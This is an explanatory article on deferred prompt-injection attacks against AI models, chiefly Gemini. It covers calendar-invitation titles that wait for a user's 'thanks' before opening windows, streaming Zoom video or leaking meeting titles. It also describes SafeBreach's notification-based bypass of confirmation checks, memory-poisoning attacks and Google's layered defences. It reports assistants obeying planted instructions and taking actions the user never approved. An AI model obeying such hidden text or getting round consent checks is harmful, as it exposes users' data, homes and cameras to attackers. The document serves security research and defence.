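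In this kind of attack, the deferred instruction waits for a "yes" in one conversation before saving an entry to memory, where the entry waits for its own condition. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) divides such attacks into injection, storage, trigger and execution. The trigger can be a keyword, the user's role, a tool's output or a time-based event. An ordinary deferred instruction is lost when the conversation ends, but a stored entry remains in memory.

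Storage also defeats defences that watch a single conversation. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describes the process with two equations, in which a session is one task:

M(t) = U(M(t − 1), τ(t))

c(t + 1) = ρ(M(t), x(t + 1))

M(t) is the memory after session t, τ(t) is the record of that session, and U is the process the product uses to update its memory. In the next session, the user brings a new task, x(t + 1), and ρ selects the memory entries that the assistant will read, c(t + 1). The attacker's text appears once, in the record of a single session, and after that it influences the assistant through the product's own memory.

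The one-turn rule would not block anything in the later session, because the assistant has read no email or document there. A rule that lasted for a whole conversation would fail too, unless the memory recorded which entries came from untrusted text.

Some entries don't need to state a condition, because many assistants fetch only the memories that resemble the user's request. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that exploits this with entries that match common requests, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting. The entry isn't used until the user asks for something similar, which triggers its retrieval. If Gemini uses saved entries in every new chat, as Android Authority reported, an attacker there would have to write the condition into the entry.

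In the clearest case on a live product, Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file caused ChatGPT to save an instruction to its memory. The condition was the broadest possible, because any later question triggered it. ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task, leaking sensitive data, before answering each one. There is less evidence on narrower conditions. Atta and colleagues ran about 1,700 tests on five models. They state in their summary that up to 49% succeeded, but their results give 70.83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they tested 96 times, compared with about 400 times for each of the other models. They also mixed stored conditions with encoded commands and fake tools, so neither figure measures how often a condition saved in one session took effect in another.

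## 2025: calendar invitations that wait for "thanks"

In February 2025, the month Rehberger published the attack on Gemini's memory, three other researchers told Google that a delayed instruction could also make Gemini open the windows of a flat. The attack required the resident only to ask Gemini about the week's events and then say "thanks".

Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of SafeBreach presented the work that August at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant, the voice assistant on Android phones. Nassi and colleagues ran all the tests on their own accounts. In most of the tests, the attacker sent the victim only a meeting invitation with instructions in its title.

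WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the attack's effects in a Tel Aviv flat, where the lights went out, the shutters rolled up and the boiler came on. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

### How a title reached the Home agent

Gemini's assistants divide their work among several components. An orchestrator, which at the time was a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, replies to the user and plans what to do. It passes each task to an agent, a component with tools for one service. The Calendar agent can list, add and delete events. The Home agent controls devices such as lights, thermostats and locks, and the Utilities agent opens apps and web addresses on an Android phone.

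Google lets only the orchestrator start an agent, so the Calendar agent cannot call the Home agent. Each agent's context is also private, and the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. In theory, this confines a hostile event title to the Calendar agent, which cannot control the user's windows.

The weakness is the output. The user has asked what is in the calendar, and an event's title is most of what there is to report. The Calendar agent therefore passes the attacker's words to the orchestrator simply by doing its job, and the orchestrator is the one component that may start any agent. The attack on the windows went like this:

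1. The attacker sends an invitation, and Google Calendar adds the event.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events, and the orchestrator starts the Calendar agent.
3. The Calendar agent fetches the events and returns them, including the title that contains the deferred instruction.
4. The orchestrator gives the user the list. The title is now in the orchestrator's own context.
5. The user says "thanks". The orchestrator reads the conversation again, treats the condition as met, and starts the Home agent with a command to open the windows.
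6. The Home agent carries out the command.

By the last step, the Home agent has no grounds for refusing the command. The command came from the only component allowed to give it, and the agent's private context contains no text from an outsider. The isolation meant to protect the agent also prevents it from seeing where the command originated.

Nassi and colleagues wrote the titles to look as though the list of events had ended and the user's message had begun. They also wrote in the titles that the user had asked for the new behaviour. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the speaker largely by the style of the text.

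The division into agents doesn't explain why the attacker had to wait, because the orchestrator has the title in its context by step 4, still in the first turn, and could start the Home agent immediately. The paper presents delayed invocation as the way around Google's restrictions but doesn't explain what stops an immediate instruction. SafeBreach later explained that when the team tried to chain agents together, Google's protections kept an injected instruction from instantly starting an unrelated agent.

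That sounds much like the one-turn rule Rehberger inferred in 2023, though perhaps a narrower version that depends on which agent read the untrusted text. Like Rehberger, the researchers were judging Google's software from the outside, and they don't report how many immediate attempts failed. But if it was the same rule, a new message from the user still reset it 15 months after Rehberger's report.

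According to SafeBreach, the team's delayed instructions still could not make Gemini save memories or schedule a recurring action.

### What happened after "thanks"

In eight of the scenarios, the hidden instructions waited for a courtesy word from the user. Three of these used the Home agent to open windows, run a boiler and switch lights, and their triggers were "thank you", "thanks", "sure" and "great". For the lights, the paper repeats the window command, evidently a copying error, so it does not include the text that controlled the lights.

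It is also unclear whether Gemini opened the windows or only their shutters. Nassi and colleagues write that it opened the windows and that a burglar could climb in. WIRED describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows in the living room and kitchen. Raising a shutter lets people see into the flat, but a burglar would still have to get through the glass.

The remaining five scenarios used the Utilities agent, which can launch other apps on the phone. They worked only on Android because they relied on permissions that Android gives Gemini. In one, the user's "thanks" made the phone's browser open the attacker's web page. Visiting a page reveals the phone's IP address, which the attacker can use to estimate the user's location, typically to a town or neighbourhood. Opening a page could also start a file download, though the paper doesn't claim that the file then ran.

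In another attack, Gemini opened a Zoom link after the user thanked it. The Zoom app joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video from the user's phone. Gemini had no permission to broadcast from the camera, but it could open Zoom, which had that permission. This is a case of Hardy's confused deputy problem with two deputies, Gemini and Zoom, instead of one.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyses the Zoom case as malware, with stages from the invitation's arrival to the video stream. The instruction persists because it stays in the calendar, but it takes effect only if the user asks about events, which "isn't guaranteed", according to the paper. Ending the conversation removes only the copy in the context, so a new conversation will pick up the instruction again if the user asks about the same week.

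The last two scenarios leaked data by having the Utilities agent open a web address. Rehberger's 2023 demonstration had no way to send data out of the account.

Nassi and colleagues used two invitations to leak the titles of a user's meetings. The first contained an instruction for Gemini to include a link in any answer about the calendar, with the titles of the user's events in the link's address. The second contained an instruction to open that link when the user said "thanks". Writing a link requires no tool, so Gemini could do it in the first turn. In the second turn, the browser requested the address, which sent six meeting titles to a server that logged them.

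They used a single email to do the same to a mailbox. Its subject line made Gemini write both the link and the deferred instruction into its answer, much as Rehberger's documents had made it repeat the planted text. The paper calls the result exfiltration of the user's emails, but the request contained only the subject of one email. A subject can still be sensitive. Witts (2025), in *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, gives an example about a $50 million funding round from the Black Hat talk.

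### Scenarios with a broader trigger, or none

Two scenarios had a much looser condition and required only that the user say an English word of three or more letters. In one, Gemini replaced its usual introduction to the week's events with a false medical diagnosis and a wish that the user would die. In the other, it deleted a random event from the calendar. Nassi and colleagues also added events this way.

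Almost any reply meets that condition, and so does the user's original request. Someone who asks Gemini to "read my events for this week" has already used several words that are long enough before Gemini reads the title. The instruction could therefore take effect in the first turn or the second, and accounts of the demonstrations differ on which. In the paper's main text, Google Assistant reads out the abuse when the user asks about meetings, but WIRED reports that this happens after the user thanks Gemini. For the deleted event, the deletion follows the request in the main text, but in the caption under the screenshots the user thanks Gemini first.

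Neither the abusive reply nor the event deletion should have needed a delay. An abusive reply is only text, and deleting an event uses the Calendar agent, which the user has already asked for, so the protection SafeBreach described would not apply to either. The spam scenario had no trigger word. The invitation's title contained an instruction for Gemini to recommend a particular Kickstarter project in every reply from then on.

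The paper does not demonstrate the other three scenarios. It cites Rehberger for the false memories and argues that an attacker could turn the spam into phishing by changing the link. It also argues that the email leak could become a worm that collects the addresses of the user's contacts and sends them the same malicious email. This is plausible, but the demonstrated leak contained no addresses, and nobody showed the cycle repeating.

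| Outcome | What triggers it | What Gemini uses | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive text | Almost any word | Its own reply | High |
| Spam | None; applies to every reply | Its own reply | Medium |
| Deleting or adding an event | Almost any word | Calendar agent | Medium |
| Opening windows | Courtesy word | Home agent | Critical |
| Turning on the boiler | Courtesy word | Home agent | High |
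| Switching lights | Courtesy word | Home agent | High |
| Downloading a file | Courtesy word | Utilities agent and browser | Medium |
| Locating the user | Courtesy word | Utilities agent and browser | High |
| Streaming video | Courtesy word | Utilities agent and Zoom | Critical |
| Leaking meeting titles | Calendar question, then "thanks" | Utilities agent and browser | Very high |
| Leaking an email's subject | Email question, then "thanks" | Utilities agent and browser | Critical |
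| Phishing | Argued from the spam case | Its own reply | Very high |
| False memory | Cited from Rehberger | Memory tool | Low |
| Worm | Argued from the email leak | Utilities agent and browser | Critical |

### Why a courtesy word suits the attacker

The attacker needs a word that the user will probably say only after the assistant has answered. People rarely say "thanks" when they ask to see their calendar, but they often say it after the answer, so the action usually happens in a later turn, when the restriction on starting agents no longer applies. More users will meet the condition that accepts almost any word, but they may meet it too early, while the restriction still applies.

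A word of thanks also contains no request, so Gemini has nothing to do except carry out the attacker's action, and the user has no reason to keep reading. If the trigger were a real question, Gemini would have to answer it too, and the user would be waiting for the answer. Someone who has put the phone away may not connect a boiler that comes on in another room with a question about Thursday's meetings. This helps the attacker less when the action is opening Zoom, which appears on the user's screen.

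The user may not have seen the planted title either. On a phone, Gemini showed only some of the events and put the others behind a "Show more" button. Information Security Buzz reported that the hidden events still entered the assistant's context, so a user could thank Gemini for a list that looked normal. Anyone who opened the calendar itself could still see the title.

The trigger can also be the answer to a closing question, as in Rehberger's memory attack. In one version of the Zoom attack that WIRED describes, Gemini asks whether there is anything else it can do, and the user's "no" starts the call. Voice makes such a reply more likely because, as SafeBreach points out, Gemini's voice assistant opens the microphone whenever it asks a question.

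All this makes a courtesy word a sensible choice, but nobody in the project measured how often people say one.

### Who can put an event in the calendar

The invitation also has to reach the calendar, which depends on the user's settings. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those the user has responded to by email. Known senders are people in the user's contacts or organisation, and anyone the user has dealt with before. Google introduced the known-senders option in July 2022 (*Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*). With this setting, a stranger's invitation still arrives by email but appears on the calendar only if the user accepts it.

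Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations. The researchers replied that they had also carried out some of the attacks through an email subject or document title. The paper prints email versions of two attacks, the Zoom call and the leaked subject line. Both have the highest risk rating, and calendar settings don't affect them, because anyone can send an email. For the windows, boiler and lights, the paper prints only event titles, so Wen's objection is stronger for those attacks.

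Nassi and colleagues answer that most people probably keep the default. That helps the attacker only if the default automatically adds strangers' invitations, and the default is hard to establish. *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a page from the scheduling service Calendly updated in September 2026, says that Google Calendar automatically adds events only from people the user has interacted with. But Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of an August 2026 change for organisations, gives the default as "From everyone". The two may describe different kinds of account, and neither establishes the default for new users in early 2025.

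Organisations can choose the default setting for their users. Brown University made known senders its default and warns that anyone who switches back will let scammers put fake events directly on their calendar. Events added before the change may remain, because Google applies a changed setting only to new invitations.

The stricter setting does not protect against attackers the user knows, and it counts colleagues as known because they belong to the same organisation. The paper's examples include a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the user is, and a former friend who wants to get into the user's flat. These people may have the strongest motive to attack one particular person.

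### Testing the risk scores

Nassi and colleagues concluded that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. They rated the likelihood of each threat by averaging six scores. An attack through an email, invitation or shared file averaged 2.5, or "very likely". Phishing averaged 2.17, or "likely", because the victim also has to type in their details.

They rated impact from negligible to critical for money, daily operations, safety and privacy, and used the worst of the four as the overall rating. The boiler's impact is moderate because it affects the user's home slightly. The windows are rated severe for safety and critical for privacy, since someone outside could photograph the resident. The doubt about shutters doesn't change the overall rating, because raising them would expose the resident just as much.

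A matrix then combines likelihood and impact. The ratings in the table above come from the paper's summary, and 10 of the 14 are high or above, which is 71%, not 73%. The paper's detailed table splits the Zoom attack into two entries, one for the mobile app and one for Google Assistant. Counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73%. Nassi and colleagues also counted 15 exploits in their DEF CON abstract and gave the figure as 73%, so it probably comes from this count.

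The discrepancy is harmless. Excluding the three scenarios without a demonstration leaves 8 of 11 rated high or above, which is also 73%. The paper's summary also rates the risk from false memories as low, although its own matrix makes it medium. Neither rating counts towards the 73%.

A percentage of scenarios is an odd measure of danger because it depends on how finely the researchers divide attacks into scenarios. The attacks on the windows, boiler and lights are the same except for the final command. Adding a fourth device with the same impact as the boiler would raise the percentage without making Gemini any less secure.

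The likelihood scores matter more. If every scenario had the same likelihood, the matrix would give these totals:

| Likelihood | Average of the six scores | Scenarios rated high or above |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 2.4 to 3.0 | 10 of 14 |
| Likely | 1.8 to below 2.4 | 10 of 14 |
| Moderately likely | 1.2 to below 1.8 | 6 of 14 |
| Unlikely | 0.6 to below 1.2 | 0 of 14 |

The result survives a fair amount of disagreement. For example, the researchers gave user interaction a 2, the score for something people do often, such as checking their calendar. They gave the same score to attacks that also need a "thanks". Lowering it to 1 for those attacks gives

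(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 1) / 6 = 2.33,

which is "likely", and the number of high risks stays at ten. An attack would have to lose five of its 15 points before the total fell to six.

Some of the other scores are also generous. The 3 for preparation time means less than a day, which is reasonable for sending an invitation whose wording already works. Finding that wording may take longer, and the paper doesn't report how long it took. Rehberger told WIRED that the attacks may require some effort, although he thought the work showed how serious they could be. The knowledge score is based on the attacker needing only the victim's email address, but with the known-senders setting, an attacker who uses the calendar must also be someone the victim knows.

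The more serious problem, already noted for the memory attack, is that the scores leave out how often Gemini follows the hidden instruction. An instruction that worked every time and one that worked once in 50 attempts would both score 2.5 if they were equally easy to send. Nassi and colleagues recorded videos of their demonstrations but don't report a success rate over repeated trials or how many wordings failed before one worked.

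The scores do support the researchers' main point, that attacking a commercial assistant does not require a cluster of expensive processors, expertise in machine learning or access to the model's internals. A laptop and a few sentences of English were enough. Wen told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited these vulnerabilities and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Those statements are evidence about how many people had tried such attacks, but not about how often a "thanks" would have opened the windows.

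## 2025 to 2026: Google's fixes and the attacks that followed

Nassi and colleagues reported the invitation attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, with videos. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, and met the researchers online on 6 March. The 90 days, counted from the report, ended on 23 May, but the researchers did not present the work until August. On 26 June, Google sent them a statement to print in their paper.

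In the statement, Google listed stronger confirmations, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text, and said all users would have these before the paper came out. Google had rerun the researchers' prompts, along with many variations, and reported that the defences held, but it gave no figures. It also described the attacks as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them in a flat. In the longer version, it called the attack "novel", but Rehberger had reported the delay to Google 15 months before the researchers did.

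### Google's five layers

Google's blog post *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025) gives the fullest account of the defences. Google had trained its Gemini 2.5 models to resist injected instructions, and the post describes five further layers around the model. None of the descriptions mentions an instruction that waits for a later turn. Whether a layer could stop such an instruction depends on when the layer acts and what it acts on.

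The content classifiers act earliest. They are separate machine learning models that examine emails and files when a user asks Gemini about them, and Google built them using attacks that outside researchers had reported. If the classifiers find malicious instructions in one email out of ten, Gemini answers from the other nine. If they find them in all ten, Gemini gives no answer. The classifiers are the most promising layer against a deferred instruction, because text that never enters the context can't be triggered later. But if they miss the email in the first turn, the planted text stays in the conversation, and Google doesn't mention examining it again when the user replies. In June, Google was still rolling the classifiers out.

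Google's "security thought reinforcement" places reminders around the content that tell the model to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in the material it is reading. This should work best when the task is clear. If the user has asked for a summary, opening a window is plainly not part of the task. After a reply like "thanks", the model has no task to return to, and the planted text supplies an explanation of what the user wants. The reminders are also only text in the context, so they can make the model less likely to obey an attacker but can't prevent it.

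Gemini also no longer displays images from outside addresses, and it removes links flagged as dangerous by Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying harmful websites. The user sees a note that Gemini has removed a suspicious link. These protections apply in every turn, so delaying an instruction doesn't bypass them. They make it harder to send data out through a link, as in the leak of meeting titles, but they don't prevent an attacker from turning on a boiler or adding a memory entry.

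User confirmation is the last layer, applied just before Gemini acts. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it finds and asks the user to confirm. In the June statement, Google extended confirmations to risky operations that involve Workspace data, other apps or devices, which would cover the windows, the boiler and the Zoom call. This layer could stop a deferred instruction that every other layer missed, unless a "yes" in the conversation is enough to approve the action.

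The fifth layer is a notice telling the user that Gemini has blocked something. It appears only after another layer has stopped an attack, but it might make the user more careful about the next reply. The notice links to Google's help article *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, which explains that Gemini may leave out suspicious content or decline to answer, and advises people to heed warnings and avoid links from untrustworthy sources. A Google page for Workspace users gives much the same advice. Neither page tells users that replying "yes" or "thanks" after Gemini has read a stranger's message could trigger an instruction hidden in it.

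### How hard a bypass was supposed to be

Nassi and colleagues had proposed their own defences: keeping each agent's context private, limiting how many agents or tools could run in succession, screening inputs and outputs with fixed rules, and asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data. They also suggested running a request twice, with and without the outside content, and consulting the user if the results differed.

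With all of this in place, they expected an attacker to need advanced expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. On the scale they had used for the original attacks, that gives

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17,

which counts as "unlikely" because it is just under 1.2. No scenario would then have posed more than a medium risk.

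The proposed limit on running agents in succession applies only within a single inference, meaning one run of the model. A deferred instruction uses the Calendar agent in one turn and the Home agent in the next, so the limit would allow both calls, just as the one-turn rule did. Running the request twice looks more useful. If the software also removed the old calendar titles from the comparison run, "thanks" would open the windows only in the original run.

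Google's defences lasted less well than the estimate suggested. On 17 August 2025, 52 days after the June statement, SafeBreach reported a way around them. Its researcher had worked from the outside, by trial and error, and did not have Google's code. Scoring the new attack on the same scale, with 0 for preparation time to be cautious, gives

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 2.0,

which is "likely". Taking off a point because the victim also has to answer a question leaves 1.83, which is still "likely". The comparison is slightly unfair to Nassi and colleagues, because their estimate assumed all of their own defences, and Google has not described running requests twice. But they had also assumed that anyone attacking a well-defended assistant would use specialist methods to disguise the prompt. SafeBreach's researcher instead looked for what Gemini would accept as permission.

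### A way in through notifications

SafeBreach published the work on 3 June 2026. The earlier attacks had mostly used calendar invitations, but this one used a message. Gemini on an Android phone can read the user's notifications aloud through its Utilities agent, which also opens apps and web addresses. Anyone who can trigger a notification, whether through SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram or Messenger, can therefore give Gemini text to read. The calendar settings that limited strangers' invitations don't prevent this.

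The planted text was similar to that of the invitation study, with minor adjustments, and it still influenced Gemini. This is surprising because Google had tested its defences against the study's prompts. Google's classifiers may not have screened WhatsApp notifications, since the company had described them as screening Workspace data such as emails and files. SafeBreach doesn't offer this explanation, and only Google knows which content the classifiers covered that August.

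Some of the harm required no tool call. Gemini could read out a false error message with a link, or a message that nobody had sent. In SafeBreach's example, the user hears that a manager wants some research documents uploaded to a Drive folder. The attacker didn't need to know a contact's name, because Gemini could attribute the false message to someone whose real notification was waiting. The habit of distrusting messages from strangers doesn't help here, because the assistant reports that the message is from a colleague. Confirmations can't help either, because only the user takes any action.

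### What the new check seemed to compare

Opening a window needs a tool, so the researcher first tried an ordinary deferred instruction, with "yes" or "thanks" as the trigger. Gemini refused every time, though SafeBreach doesn't give the number of attempts. The result clearly differs from early 2025, when the same kind of instruction worked in Nassi and colleagues' demonstrations.

The researcher then looked for requests that Gemini would still carry out, and found two.

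| What Gemini had just told the user | What the user replied | Did the window open? |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that did not offer to open the window | "Yes" or "thanks", the planted trigger | No, in every attempt |
| Nothing about the window | An explicit request to open it | Yes |
| A question asking whether to open the window, which the planted text had told it to ask | "Yes" | Yes |

From these results, the researcher inferred that Google's software compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output. Let m(t) be the user's message in turn t and a(t − 1) Gemini's previous answer. For a sensitive tool call c, the inferred rule is:

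allow(c, t) if and only if m(t), read as a reply to a(t − 1), requests or approves c

The new rule is much better than the one-turn rule. A user who says "Thanks" after a list of meetings hasn't approved any action, so the Home agent stays off, whether in turn 2 or turn 10. The new rule would also have stopped Rehberger's first demonstration, because the user's second message had nothing to do with a document about cats. It hardly inconveniences honest users, who can still ask Gemini to open a window after reading their mail.

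Like the one-turn rule, this one is an outsider's reconstruction, and Google has not published it. The same three results could occur without a separate check if training had taught Gemini to ignore planted conditions but still act on a "yes" to its own question. The newer models had received such training, while Nassi and colleagues had attacked older ones. The difference matters for a fix because Google can change a software rule quickly but has to retrain a model to change its behavior.

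The last row of the table is a problem under either explanation, because Google had promised explicit approval for operations that control devices. In SafeBreach's test, a "yes" in the conversation was apparently enough, and the question it answered came from the attacker. Users can't tell a genuine confirmation request from a planted one if both are questions in Gemini's own words.

### Why voice makes the gap wider

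A planted question is harmless if the user understands it, because someone who hears Gemini offer to open the window for no reason will say no or at least wonder why. SafeBreach therefore had Gemini ask for permission in a part of the answer that the user would not take in, and ask a harmless question alongside it, so that a "yes" to the harmless question also counted as permission. SafeBreach calls this technique Fake Context Alignment.

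The error in the inferred rule is that it treats the user's message m(t) as a reply to a(t − 1), Gemini's full previous answer. Real consent requires that m(t) approve the action when read as a reply to p(t − 1), the part of that answer the user perceived and understood. The two readings give the same result when the user has read and understood everything, but an attacker who can influence the answer can make them differ.

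On a screen, a careful reader can make up most of the difference by rereading the whole answer. A voice user hears at most what the phone speaks, which may not match everything it displays, and can't reread a spoken sentence. Someone who is driving can't check the screen.

SafeBreach points out that people holding a phone can swipe down to see their notifications, so those who ask Gemini to read them aloud are more likely to be driving or busy with their hands. If so, the attack reaches people when they are least able to notice it. SafeBreach has no figures on how people use the feature, though, and typed conversations have a milder version of the same problem because people skim long answers.

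The victim still has to ask Gemini for their notifications while the attacker's message is among them, ignore anything odd in the answer, and say "yes". SafeBreach shows the attacks in videos but doesn't report how often they succeeded. It provides strong evidence that Gemini could be misled in this way, but little evidence of how many users would go along with it.

### What the new method reached

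Once the user replied "yes", SafeBreach could again open windows, open web pages and start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. According to SafeBreach, these were almost all the attacks that people assumed Google had fixed after the invitation study.

The Zoom attack had become harder because Gemini now checked web addresses against Safe Browsing and opened only those the service recognised as safe. It also seemed to refuse addresses with extra parameters, even on safe domains. The researcher got past these restrictions because Gemini checked only the address it was given, not its final destination. For the video, the researcher set up the test phone so that SafeBreach's own web address pointed to a local server. The demonstration therefore shows what Gemini would do if an attacker controlled a site with a good reputation, which SafeBreach argues is not difficult to get.

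SafeBreach's list of repeated attacks doesn't include the leaks of meeting titles and email subjects. The stricter treatment of web addresses may have made these leaks harder, but SafeBreach doesn't say whether it tried them.

Fake Context Alignment also saved a memory and scheduled a recurring action. Deferred instructions had done neither in the invitation project, although Rehberger had used one to save false memories in December 2024. SafeBreach suspected that Google checked these two features more strictly. It thought the new method passed because the conversation now contained what looked like the user's explicit agreement, which the stricter check presumably required.

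In the demonstration, Gemini saved a harmless memory, that the user's name was Danny. But Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, so SafeBreach warns that an entry planted through a phone could affect Gemini on the same person's computer, tablet or smart speaker. The recurring task may be more serious. It had Gemini read the user's recent messages every evening without the user asking, and those could include a new message from the attacker. SafeBreach demonstrated how to create the task but not how to use it for a second attack.

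### Google's second fix

On 14 November 2025, 89 days after the report, Google confirmed to SafeBreach that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks, including the delayed ones. SafeBreach waited another six months before publishing.

The confirmation mentions the classifier but no change to how Gemini interprets a "yes", though Google may have changed that as well. If it did not, Gemini would still treat a planted question as a request for permission whenever the text behind it got past the classifier, and the protection would depend on recognising the attacker's wording. SafeBreach is pessimistic about this approach, arguing that as long as one model receives the product's instructions and everyone else's text together, an attacker only has to look legitimate. SafeBreach sells security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its two successful projects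 against the same assistant support it.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), published in April 2026, describes how Google updates these defences. Staff reproduce each new attack and add it to a catalogue. They then use AI to generate variants, train the classifiers on some of them, and test on the rest. They also simulate attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without a new defence, to measure how much the defence helps.

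This process should make it hard to reuse a known attack with different words. It gives less assurance against new kinds of attack, because Google tests on variants from the same catalogue it trains on. In August 2025, that catalogue presumably did not include planting a question to obtain a "yes". The post gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the classifiers improved between June and November.

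For urgent cases, Google relies on fixed rules that it can change by editing a configuration, without retraining. These include user confirmations, link cleaning, and policies on which tools may follow one another. A policy on tool sequences could stop a deferred instruction only if it covered the whole conversation rather than restarting with each user message, and Gavish doesn't specify which Google's policies do. He writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and David C took a similar view for the National Cyber Security Centre.

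Thinkst's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a conference talk in which Rehberger demonstrated attacks on Gemini, Copilot and other assistants, including several not previously public. He combined delayed tool invocation with "intent activation tricks" to get past existing defences. The abstract doesn't explain these tricks, but the name suggests that he made an action look like something the user had intended, which would be the same weakness that SafeBreach used. Rehberger also complains more broadly that new AI systems keep reintroducing known kinds of vulnerability, even where simple fixes exist, and that insecure defaults leave users responsible for the consequences.

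Google has since described a stricter design for a different product, Workspace Studio, which lets people build automated workflows, or "flows", that run without a conversation. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026), a Google post from August, explains that an organisation can require the owner's approval before a flow sends sensitive data outside it. The owner sees the request on a separate page and isn't answering the model, so a reply to a question planted in an email can't pass for approval.

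Studio also gives each flow its own limited permissions. A flow built to send email can't open Drive, so an attacker who takes over the flow can't either. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. One of Studio's classifiers monitors the prompt, the fetched content and the output throughout the run, and stops the flow if it starts to depart from its purpose.

Some of this design would be hard to copy in Gemini. The owner of a flow decides in advance what it is for, so Google can work out the permissions before it runs. But someone talking to an assistant may ask about the calendar, then a document, then the heating, and expect all of it to work. A flow also has no user who says "thanks" halfway through, so Google doesn't have to work out how to interpret such replies.

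### How companies classify the reports

Google came to treat deferred instructions more urgently over two years, although the basic technique hardly changed. The table compares Google's decisions with those of Microsoft and OpenAI on similar reports.

| Company and date of report | What the researcher showed | How the company treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, November 2023 | A private document appearing in the user's own chat | An issue to track |
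| Google, December 2024 | False memories | An abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact |
| Google, February 2025 | Open windows, streamed video, leaked meeting titles | High-priority work, though it called the attacks "theoretical" |
| Google, August 2025 | Windows and video again, with memories and a recurring task | High-priority work on acknowledged vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft, early 2024 | An email summary that changed with the reader | No immediate servicing |
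| Microsoft, 2025 | False memories and leaked data in Copilot | A security vulnerability with a CVE number |
| OpenAI, 2024 | False memories in ChatGPT, from an immediate instruction | A model safety issue, not a security vulnerability |

The companies seem to have judged each report by the damage it showed. That is reasonable when engineers have limited time, but it underrates a method that works on many tools. Google rated delayed injection a minor problem when it led to a silly memory entry, but two months later researchers used it to operate a boiler.

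Calling a flaw a safety issue rather than a vulnerability also has practical effects. A CVE number is a public identifier for a security flaw, which an organisation's security staff can use to check whether the flaw has been dealt with. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24299 to the Copilot flaws that Rehberger reported in 2025. Those flaws included a way to send data out, so the CVE isn't evidence that Microsoft would treat a delayed instruction alone as a vulnerability.

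However, Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) addressed the technique by name, describing delayed tool invocation as an attack whose power comes from the time between reading the text and acting on it. The delay in its example is much longer than in Rehberger's. The assistant reads a document and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message from the user in an unrelated conversation triggers the hidden instruction, which changes the assistant's memory so that the attacker receives all updates to the user's schedule.

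Microsoft's example works only if something carries the text into a new conversation, such as a record of earlier chats or a search that finds the document again.

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot saves anything to memory, Microsoft's classifiers inspect the content and remove malicious text. A second system, Task Adherence, is designed to examine every explicit memory write for signs that the tool call doesn't fit the task. Both checks apply however long the instruction has waited. But Task Adherence still needs a correct account of what the user wanted, and SafeBreach's attack on Gemini worked by falsifying that account.

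## 2026: measuring deferred against immediate instructions

By the summer of 2026, researchers had made Gemini open windows, save false memories and start video calls after the user replied "yes" or "thanks". None of them had published how often the method failed, or how often the same request would have worked as an immediate instruction. Szczepaniak, Feldman, Viner and Nassi measured both in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, which appeared in September. Across seven models, deferred instructions succeeded in 16.5% of trials on average and immediate ones in 2.4%.

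An "explosive prompt", in their terms, is a deferred instruction planted in a single piece of retrieved text.

### The paired experiment

The team used 896 pairs of planted texts. The texts in each pair have the same goal and appear in the same kind of document, but one is a command and the other makes the command depend on something the user will say later. About 100 pairs cover each of nine goals, including stealing data, sending the user's money to the attacker and letting an outsider into a Slack workspace.

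The tests ran in AgentDojo, a public test environment that gives a model working tools for a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank and travel service. The planted text was in content a stranger could write, such as an email, web page, bank transaction or hotel review.

Every trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the planted text while doing a task for the user. In the second, the user sent a harmless message containing the trigger. The trials with immediate instructions used the same two messages.

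A trial counted as a success if, in either turn, the model made the tool call the team had assigned to the goal beforehand, such as a payment for the fraud goal. The call had to run, so only writing about sending money did not count. The criterion depends mainly on which tool the model used, so a payment to the wrong account would apparently count too.

| Model | Immediate | Deferred | Deferred, and acted only after the trigger |
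|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | About 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | About 2% |
| Mean | 2.4% | 16.5% | About 15% |

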